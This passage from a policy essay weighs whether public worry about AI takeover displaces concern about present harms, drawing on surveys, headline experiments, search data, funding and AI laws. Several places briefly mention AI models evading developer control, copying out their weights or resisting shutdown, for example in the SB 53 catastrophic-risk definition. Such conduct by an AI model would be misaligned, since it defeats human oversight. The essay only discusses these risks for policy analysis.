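If people had a finite pool of worry, we would expect the reverse. But the survey took place only once, with no prewar answers for comparison, and people inclined to worry may give high answers to both questions in any year. Respondents also may not have distinguished climate change from the war's environmental damage, which included the destruction of the Kakhovka dam. Other research on war has found different results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite experiments by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered support for climate policy among Europeans whom neither had directly affected. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

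The result that best fits the finite pool of worry comes from Nanjing, in eastern China. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 508 residents interviewed face to face in 2018 and 2019 with answers from 500 residents who completed online questionnaires in 2022. The later group thought smog significantly less dangerous to their health and were more willing to accept any given level of fine-particle pollution. People can see smog and feel it in their throats, so one might expect worry about it to be harder to displace than worry about climate change.

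The air had also become cleaner, which could explain the drop in concern. To test this, Liu and colleagues estimated how much pollution each person breathed in, and found that the estimate didn't predict how dangerous people thought smog was. This check is weaker than it looks, because the estimates depend partly on body weight and hours spent outdoors, which have little to do with how clear the sky seemed. The two groups also consisted of different people, and people may answer an interviewer differently from a web form. Liu and colleagues got the same result after reweighting the sample to match the city's population, but they don't claim that the pandemic caused the drop.

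Liu and colleagues also looked at 12,985 posts from Nanjing on the social network Weibo. Posts about air pollution dominated in 2019 and declined gradually over the next two years while posts about COVID-19 surged. They read this as support for a finite pool of attention, in line with the studies of Twitter.

Their third source was the World Risk Poll, in which people in more than 100 countries name the single greatest risk to their safety in daily life. Between 2019 and 2021 the share naming a health risk rose from 14.7% to 19.6%, and the share naming pollution fell from 0.62% to 0.38%. These shifts are weaker evidence of crowding out than they appear, because anyone who names health can't also name pollution, however worried they still are about it. Questions that allow only one answer will tend to show crowding out, but separate ratings of each danger, which the AI experiments used, can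 easily miss it.

All these studies also concern threats with separate causes, whereas takeover, AI-enabled fraud and automation all involve the same technology. A story about one may therefore remind people of the others. That should help worry spread between them, although Sisco and colleagues found that perceived connections between COVID-19 and climate change didn't fully explain why worry about the two rose together. The shared technology could equally make these worries compete more, if people think of "AI" as one issue and associate it with whichever danger they heard about last.

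### An experiment with headlines

The main test on AI itself comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies in advance, so that they couldn't pick a convenient result afterwards and present it as what they had set out to test.

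Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. The first group's headlines presented AI as an existential threat, the second's covered its immediate harms, and the third's covered its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study used a capability question, which asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. After that study, Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this wording mixed how probable a harm was with how bad it would be. The second study therefore asked separately about likelihood, meaning the chance of the outcome within ten years, and impact, meaning how significant it would be if it happened.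 The third study asked all three questions.

Study 1 took place in February with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on each scale. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P-value is raised to account for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want the adjusted value below 0.05.

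| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
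| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. Six of the seven results for immediate risks are also positive, though only the one from Study 1 is statistically reliable. Most of the seven should be negative if the headlines had displaced concern about immediate harms. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate risks above existential ones on capability and likelihood, regardless of what they had read.

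The exception is the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale. This would have counted as a clear effect without the adjustment for multiple tests, but narrowly missed the usual threshold with it. Study 3 found a small rise. The fall in Study 2 may have been a fluke, but the studies also differed. Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every statement about immediate risks, whereas people in Study 2 each rated one picked at random. Simply averaging the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which chance could easily produce.

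The fall may also reflect a contrast effect rather than a general loss of concern. Someone who has just read about human extinction may find job loss less important by comparison and still think it just as likely. The Study 2 results fit this reading better, since the rated likelihood of immediate harms didn't fall (if anything it rose). Critics could fairly reply that this contrast is what worries them, because people set priorities by comparing dangers.

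In Study 3, participants gave existential risks about the same impact score as immediate ones, which is odd because anyone taking the question literally would rate the end of humanity far above a biased algorithm. Many participants probably used the upper part of the scale for anything bad. If so, the ratings are a poor measure of how people compare the two kinds of risk.

### How much can five headlines displace?

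Study 3's published P-values suggest a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way for the headlines' effect on ratings of the likelihood and impact of immediate risks. A fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely. This is good evidence that reading a handful of alarming headlines doesn't make people forget about other harms.

The experiment is much weaker evidence against a finite pool of worry. The headlines raised the capability rating for existential risk by only about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale. If worry were a fixed quantity, and this small increase came partly out of worry about immediate AI harms and partly out of worry about money, health and war, the loss to each would have been too small for the experiment to detect. COVID-19 was a stronger test because it gave people far more to worry about than five headlines on a survey site did.

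Longer exposure can move people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after about an hour of talk, debate and questions on whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. Soares, the speaker, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among those who had known little about the subject. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. The survey also had no questions about other AI risks, so nobody knows whether the newcomers left less worried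 about fraud or unemployment. An experiment that combined an hour of argument with Hoes and Gilardi's questions would be a better test than either study.

The fieldwork also dates from the first half of 2024, when warnings of extinction were familiar but not constant. It can't show how days of coverage of Coxon's post affected readers in September 2026. No other team appears to have repeated the experiment.

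In a later study on AI and jobs, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. Greater worry may therefore not increase support for policy. Getting people to act is harder still, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigns based on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation.

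Hoes and Gilardi tested whether alarm about one risk weakens existing concern about another. They didn't test whether coverage of one risk keeps people from hearing about another. Their control group read no headlines, so people who read about extinction didn't miss any story that the control group saw. In a newspaper, a story about takeover may run in place of one about a faulty medical system, and then readers never learn about the faulty system, even if they could worry about both. Mollick and the *Noema* article describe something closer to this second process.

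Giving the control group nothing to read also causes a smaller problem. Reading anything about AI might make its harms seem more likely. If so, that effect, rather than the warnings themselves, could explain some of the slight rise in concern about immediate risks. It could also hide a small drop in that concern caused by the warnings.

**Ratings are a poor guide to what people would put first if they had to choose**, because a person can give every item on a list nine out of ten. The article's first two studies included ranking tasks, but its test of distraction rests on the separate ratings. Ratings and choices differ even among specialists. When Saeri and colleagues had AI experts pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, treated as one risk, came eighth out of 24. Ranked by the severity ratings, it came twentieth. Part of that gap arises because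 experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top three from the whole list.

The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi name are bias, misinformation, deepfakes and job loss, which cover only part of misuse and part of economic disruption. They don't mention AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks or failures in life-critical systems. Headlines about AI takeover might raise concern about engineered pandemics, since both dangers involve mass death, but not about a hospital's diagnostic software. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

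Defenders of talk about takeover have sometimes treated the study as settling the question. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says the distraction claim "simply is not true". The essay rightly notes that Hoes had announced the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had ran against the finding. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a fairer reading, in which the experiments count against a simple version of distraction within individuals but leave open whether talk about takeover diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

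### Do people who fear one AI risk fear the others?

People who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others too, at least for the risks that pollsters ask about. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults from August 2024. The survey asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, reduced human connection and job loss. Every pair of concerns was positively associated, with moderate scores of 0.33 to 0.45 on a measure where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. For example, the score for job loss and misuse of personal information was 0.38.

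Rafe and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts people into groups by their pattern of answers. It found four:

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread out, with many not very concerned |

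On the six concerns, the four groups seem to differ mainly in how worried they are overall. No group was alarmed about jobs but relaxed about bias, a pattern one might expect if worry about one AI danger pushed out worry about the rest. Rafe and colleagues stress that the groups differ in kind and not just in degree, which seems right for trust in AI.

The survey had no question about takeover or weapons, so it can't show whether fear of takeover belongs to the same cluster. It's also risky to conclude from the survey that AI worries cause one another, because people in the most alarmed group were also the most likely to see speeding, drunk driving and drivers on their phones as serious problems where they lived. Fear of chatbots is unlikely to cause fear of drunk drivers, and Rafe and colleagues think that both reflect a broader outlook on risk. Some of the pattern may also arise because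 the six AI questions used the same five-point scale and some people choose the strongest answer to every question.

A positive correlation like this is compatible with crowding out. For example, an anxious person might rate worry about takeover at 7 and worry about jobs at 8, while a calm person rates them at 2 and 3. After both read a frightening article about takeover, the anxious person's ratings change to 9 and 7, and the calm person's to 4 and 2. The article has made both people less worried about jobs, but a survey would still find a positive correlation because the anxious person is still more worried about both dangers. The correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show whether each person is less worried about jobs than they would otherwise have been.

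There is experimental evidence of this effect. In April 2020, Bostrom and colleagues randomly assigned 3,203 American adults to a short survey about either the coronavirus or climate change. At the end, 800 of them saw a list of six kinds of publicly funded research, three for each threat, and ticked the ones they supported. People who took the virus survey ticked an average of 0.61 kinds of climate research, compared with 1.00 among those who took the climate survey. In the virus group, 64% ticked no climate research, compared with 41% in the climate group. There was a similar but smaller difference in support for pandemic research, with an average of 1.45 kinds ticked after the climate survey and 1.72 after the virus survey.

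Among the same 800 people, those who supported more pandemic research also tended to support more climate research, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for political orientation. But thinking about either threat for a few minutes shifted support towards research on that threat and away from research on the other, relative to the other group.

No group answered neutral questions first, so it's unclear whether thinking about the virus lowered support for climate research or thinking about the climate raised it. Only the first would be crowding out. The study also measured support for spending taxpayers' money rather than worry, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some of the effect may come from people accepting that public resources are finite. If they're right, someone who reads about AI takeover could remain just as worried about AI-enabled fraud but be less willing to pay to address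 it.

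## Where have public attention and money gone?

Measuring how months of news affect a whole country's attention requires comparing records from before and after takeover fears reached the news, which a test using five headlines on a survey site can't do. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, seems to have been the first to attempt such a comparison, in late 2023. The dividing line was spring 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in AI training, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and executives and researchers signed the extinction statement. Grunewald acknowledged being closer to people who worry about existential risk than to those who work on present harms, but complained that both sides were asserting an answer without checking.

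### What people searched for

Grunewald examined Google search data from January 2022 onwards for four subjects (algorithmic bias, AI ethics, lethal autonomous weapons and copyright), five prominent critics of present harms, and five organisations that work on those harms. Searches for 11 of these 14 terms were higher after spring 2023 than between ChatGPT's release and that spring.

Those searches might have risen further without the talk of extinction, so Grunewald also built a simple causal model. In it, general interest in AI raises searches about existential risk and about subjects such as copyright alike. To remove that shared influence, Grunewald in effect compared periods when general interest in AI was similar but interest in existential risk differed. The calculation amounts to an equation for each subject:

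searches for the subject = *b* × searches about existential risk + *c* × searches about AI in general + everything else

The number *b* is the effect of interest in existential risk. Grunewald measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a series usually varies. An effect of 0.3 is fairly weak, about the same as moving from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. The table gives six of the 14 results, each with the range of values that fits the data at the usual 95% level.

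| Search term | Effect of interest in existential risk | 95% range | Change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

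An increase of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Only four of the study's 14 effects are distinguishable from zero, two positive and two negative. The effect on copyright was the most negative, even though searches for copyright rose the most. If the model is right, interest in copyright would have grown even more without the talk of takeover, which is how crowding out would appear in a growing field.

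The two clear negative effects are on topics, while the two clear positive ones are on an organisation and a person. Bender, a linguist, is a well-known critic of claims about AI's powers, and a journalist writing about extinction needs someone to quote on the other side. Readers may then look up the critic without looking up the harms the critic works on. Grunewald found that advocates on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. That is good evidence that the critics weren't silenced, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence of interest in their causes.

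**The model works only if nothing except general interest in AI moves both series at once**, but many other things could. If a Senate committee questioned an AI executive about both extinction and musicians' royalties, searches for both would rise, masking any displacement. If lawsuits over training data gathered pace just as the spring's interest in extinction was fading, talk of existential risk would seem to have been suppressing interest in copyright, even if the two were unrelated. "Copyright" is also a poor search term because people look it up for reasons unrelated to AI. Grunewald calls the model inaccurate and its results weak evidence, which seems right. The results cast doubt on a large and immediate collapse of interest in present harms, but not on a modest one.

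Grunewald's search terms don't include fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs or failures in life-critical systems, though they do include autonomous weapons, which may overlap with the last category. The figures are therefore mainly a test of the distraction argument as AI ethics researchers made it in 2023.

Because Grunewald put every series on its own scale, the figures can't show how many people were looking up extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide had followed conversations with a chatbot. If the public had only limited interest in looking up AI risks, very little of it went to extinction. The data stop before the warnings of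 September 2026, which reached far more people.

Grunewald also considered whether climate change had distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Santosh Harish, an expert on air pollution, thought it hadn't. Rich countries took up climate change after they had air pollution under some control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. But Grunewald notes that pollution deaths could have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention, so this precedent, like the search data, doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

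### Who got the money

The funding evidence from 2023 consists of grants from two American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, to three organisations that work on present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Several grants grew. For example, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised Ford's yearly support from about $110,000 to about $440,000.

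In total, though, the grants on Grunewald's list rose by less than inflation. The two foundations committed $3.07 million to the three organisations in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023. The list ends in November 2023, so a late renewal could change the comparison. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 grants may have been in progress before anyone signed the extinction statement. Grunewald concludes only that the worst and fastest kinds of defunding didn't happen, and that slower and milder ones still could.

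On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced a larger sum, more than $200 million, for work on present harms, but set no timeline. If the summit's focus on catastrophe prompted the pledge, then talk of AI takeover increased funding for work on present harms, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that.

Nobody seems to have extended this exercise to 2026, or to have published a breakdown of philanthropic, government and company spending across misuse, accidents, economic disruption and loss of control. There is no such breakdown of research staff either. Both would be hard to produce because some work belongs in more than one category. An engineer who stops thieves from stealing a model's weights also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out, so the same salary counts as spending on both misuse and loss of control. Most people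 who deal with AI's present harms work in banks' fraud departments, aviation regulators and unemployment offices, and don't have "AI" in their job titles. A comparison of "AI safety" budgets with "AI ethics" budgets would leave them out and understate spending on present harms.

Campaign money is easier to find than grant money, and there is far more of it. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on campaign strategy, a political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action. The $125 million is 38 times what Ford and MacArthur committed to the three organisations in 2023. In Britain, AI companies and their allies held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered all other voices by 8.7 to 1. People who want rules against deepfakes and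 people who want rules against takeover may be competing for small sums while both lose to lobbying against rules in general.

### What people say worries them

Public attention to AI takeover started from a low base. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9% of British adults named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

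In 2025 and early 2026, surveys that offered a list of AI harms mostly found jobs and deception near the top. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports an Anthropic survey in which 64% of Americans worried about AI costing jobs, 56% about losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. *What’s scaring people about AI* (Travis M.) compared 16 concerns among Americans in October 2025 and found misinformation, scams and authoritarian control well ahead of the rest. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April 2026 Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. In Britain, King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that seven in ten people worry about AI's economic effects.

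YouGov, Pew Research Center and Gallup have each asked Americans the same question more than once, which gives a rough idea of whether fear of takeover has grown at the expense of other worries about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers fear of extinction. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes rising concern about jobs, with Pew's figures for each age group. Gallup has asked about jobs over the next ten years.

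| Who, and what they think | Earlier | 2026 | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% | YouGov |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% | YouGov |
| Adults expecting AI to reduce US jobs within 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% | Gallup |
| Aged 18–29, expecting fewer jobs over 20 years | 61% (2024) | 73% | Pew Research Center |
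| Aged 30–49, the same | 66% (2024) | 74% | Pew Research Center |
| Aged 50–64, the same | 69% (2024) | 72% | Pew Research Center |
| Aged 65 and over, the same | 58% (2024) | 63% | Pew Research Center |

Concern about extinction rose 19 points among liberals over three years and didn't change among conservatives. Concern about jobs rose in every age group. If the public had a fixed amount of concern about AI, both shouldn't have risen. Some displacement could still have occurred even though the total grew. If concern about extinction displaces concern about jobs, then concern about jobs should have grown more slowly among liberals than among conservatives over the same three years. Any pollster who has asked the same people both questions could check this.

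Polls found widespread concern about human survival after the warnings of September 2026. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing so.

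This is the best poll on the public's priorities, because it made respondents choose and was taken three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when they should have been most likely to pick takeover. Misuse still led by 19 points. We can't tell from the poll whether that lead was larger in August. It repeated one question from March, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had barely changed, with 53% expecting more harm.

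*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

### Did fear of losing control halve?

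*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, however, states that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. It attributes this statistic to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI. If this were true, years of takeover warnings would have backfired.

There are good reasons to doubt it. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) is based on a June 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, so the 67% must come from an earlier survey. The essay doesn't give the wording of either question. Two of Seismic's staff co-wrote the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, published in November 2025. It describes concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60%, citing Seismic's survey among others.

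Both statements could be accurate if the questions differed. Someone who says they are concerned about losing control of AI when asked directly might not select it from a list of worries, so switching from a direct question to a list could easily turn 67% into 36%. Until it's established that the two surveys asked the same thing, the fall shouldn't count as evidence. YouGov's figures also make a general halving hard to believe, at least in the United States.

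### How AI ranks against everything else

Worry about AI as a whole competes with worry about war, prices and crime. In Seismic's 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. By June 2026, respondents to a poll in rich and emerging economies ranked it above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry (GZERO Media, 2026). The two polls covered different countries and different lists of concerns, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, worry about AI seems to have been growing relative to other worries. While that continues, worry about takeover and worry about job loss can both grow without displacing each other. The crowding out that Mollick describes would be more likely once that growth stopped.

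### Which fears move people to act

Many people can share a fear without writing to their legislators about it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans and 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method makes people choose between messages, which rating each one separately does not.

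Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and inequality and mental health did less well. Existential risk came last overall, although 18-to-24-year-olds placed it fourth of the six. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

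People who pick a message as compelling may not act on it. In focus groups for the same project, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a preregistered randomised trial run in March 2026 by the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms.

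| Harm | Mobilisation score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, so the index is probably relative to the best performer. Extinction's score of 14 would then mean that it did far worse than environmental harm, not that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but that figure covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show which harm produced the signatures.

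Extinction came last in both studies. Jobs came first of six themes in America and only near the middle in Britain, but Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental messages, so the American study could not compare jobs with the theme that did best in Britain. The environmental result should also be tested again because the researchers may sympathise with the climate movement. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Social Change Lab's request on Manifund for money to run such experiments, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the group's donors, and the group's founder worked with Extinction Rebellion. Preregistration limits how far such sympathies could shape the analysis, though they might still affect how vividly each harm was described. Other evidence fits the result. Brodeur found that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation, and local campaigns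 against data centres have drawn larger crowds than any march about extinction.

A much larger experiment suggests that even the fear of losing jobs changes people's opinions more easily than it gets them to act. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, while a control group read none. All participants could then say whether they would sign a petition and follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

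The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised the share wanting politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about 3 points. A follow-up around two months later found no lasting effect on policy views. Almost 43% of the sample said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did.

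Battiston and colleagues tested no message about takeover, so they can't rank it against jobs. But their gap between 43% and 3% is a reason for caution about the other two studies. The same caution applies to Kestin and Soares's finding that, after the Harvard debate on extinction, 96% of respondents agreed the risk should be a global priority, because agreeing required nothing further of them.

The weak results for extinction may also be out of date. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how groups of conservative and liberal Americans reacted in July and August 2026 to a script in favour of AI safeguards. The July version backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, a split that also appears in YouGov's figures.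 In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Participants no longer treated the claims about catastrophe as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

The groups were small, and Engagious was looking for a message that would work. But the most effective script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and only then reached takeover. The present harms made the later claims more credible. Here, concern about present harms supported concern about takeover, which is close to the opposite of distraction. The critics' complaint, however, is that concern about takeover draws attention away from present harms.

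Some campaigners with different concerns about AI have already marched together. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a march through London in February 2026 organised by PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction, and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with existing harms. About 300 people came, half from each group, so perhaps 150 marched out of fear of takeover. The organisers called it the largest protest ever held solely about AI's risks. In the same period, 1,800 people signed a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead.

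### The public, the press and the specialists

AI takeover does not dominate public attention. Many people worry about it when a pollster raises it, but they rarely looked it up before 2026. They also rank misuse above it, and of the themes tested, it is the least effective at getting them to act.

The press is harder to judge, and Mollick's complaint has the most force there. There doesn't seem to be a year-by-year count of news stories that separates takeover from fraud, failures in life-critical systems and lost jobs. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, and only 3.2% of them analysed news media. Takeover clearly led the news for part of September 2026. A few weeks earlier, however, most of Engagious' participants had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in, one of the year's most alarming loss-of-control stories.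 Press attention to takeover probably comes in bursts, with long gaps in which most readers see little of it, but this is a guess without a count of stories.

Specialists' attention to AI takeover varies by field. Biały and colleagues were surprised to find artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, almost absent from the empirical studies of public attitudes they reviewed. Those studies focused far more on security, healthcare and public administration. Takeover is a central subject inside the leading AI companies, as the reaction to Coxon showed.

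The extinction message has also persuaded politicians. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The team did this by talking about extinction. A message that doesn't move most voters can therefore still take up legislators' time. If concern about takeover is crowding out other AI risks anywhere, it is more likely to be in a parliament than among the public, because a parliament has fixed hours and a small number of people decide what gets debated.

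## Which risks do laws and company safety rules cover?

Nobody seems to have measured how much time legislators spend on each AI risk, but the rules they have written are public. If fear of takeover dominated policy, those rules should deal mostly with loss of control.

The rules for the most advanced models give misuse at least as much space as loss of control, but they leave out lost jobs almost completely. These rules are a small part of AI law. Most AI laws and bills in American states concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

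### What became of the efforts of 2023

The British government focused the Bletchley summit on extreme risks from the most advanced models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration, and Britain founded the AI Safety Institute to test models. Later hosts broadened the agenda. France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and made the future of work one of its themes.

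President Biden's executive order, signed days before Bletchley, also made developers of the largest models share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the whole order on taking office in January 2025. This ended its measures on both present harms and future dangers, so neither can have displaced the other. A later federal order set up only a voluntary scheme for the most advanced models. It left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power brings a model under the scheme, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

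In November 2026 the British Prime Minister's Office proposed a new agreement for the G20 countries, the "Manchester Compact", in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announcement's title recalls Bletchley's priorities, but disclosure and independent checks could apply as easily to a faulty medical system as to a model that resists being shut down. The four headings do not include employment, which Biden's order did cover.

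### What the rules require

| Instrument | Misuse | Accidents | Economic disruption | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: rules on particular uses | Bans on some uses | A main target, along with unfair decisions | Covers how AI picks whom to hire, not how many jobs remain | Indirect, through human oversight |
| EU code of practice for the most advanced models | Developers must always assess weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Developers assess them if they identify a risk, and report serious incidents | Developers assess it if they identify a risk | Developers must always assess it |
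| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Weapons, and some crimes and cyberattacks | Mostly outside | Outside | Covered |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks | Not in the sponsors' summary | Not in the sponsors' summary | Main target |

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. California's came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it. Developers must look for risks that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

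1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision could be misuse or loss of control, depending on whether somebody told the model to do it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same definition, and so does the engrossed version of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

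California's and New York's laws don't cover economic disruption. Job losses don't count as property damage, and both laws exclude falls in share value. California's law does mention workers, as whistleblowers and through labour organisations, which get three of the 14 seats on a body that would plan a public computing cluster.

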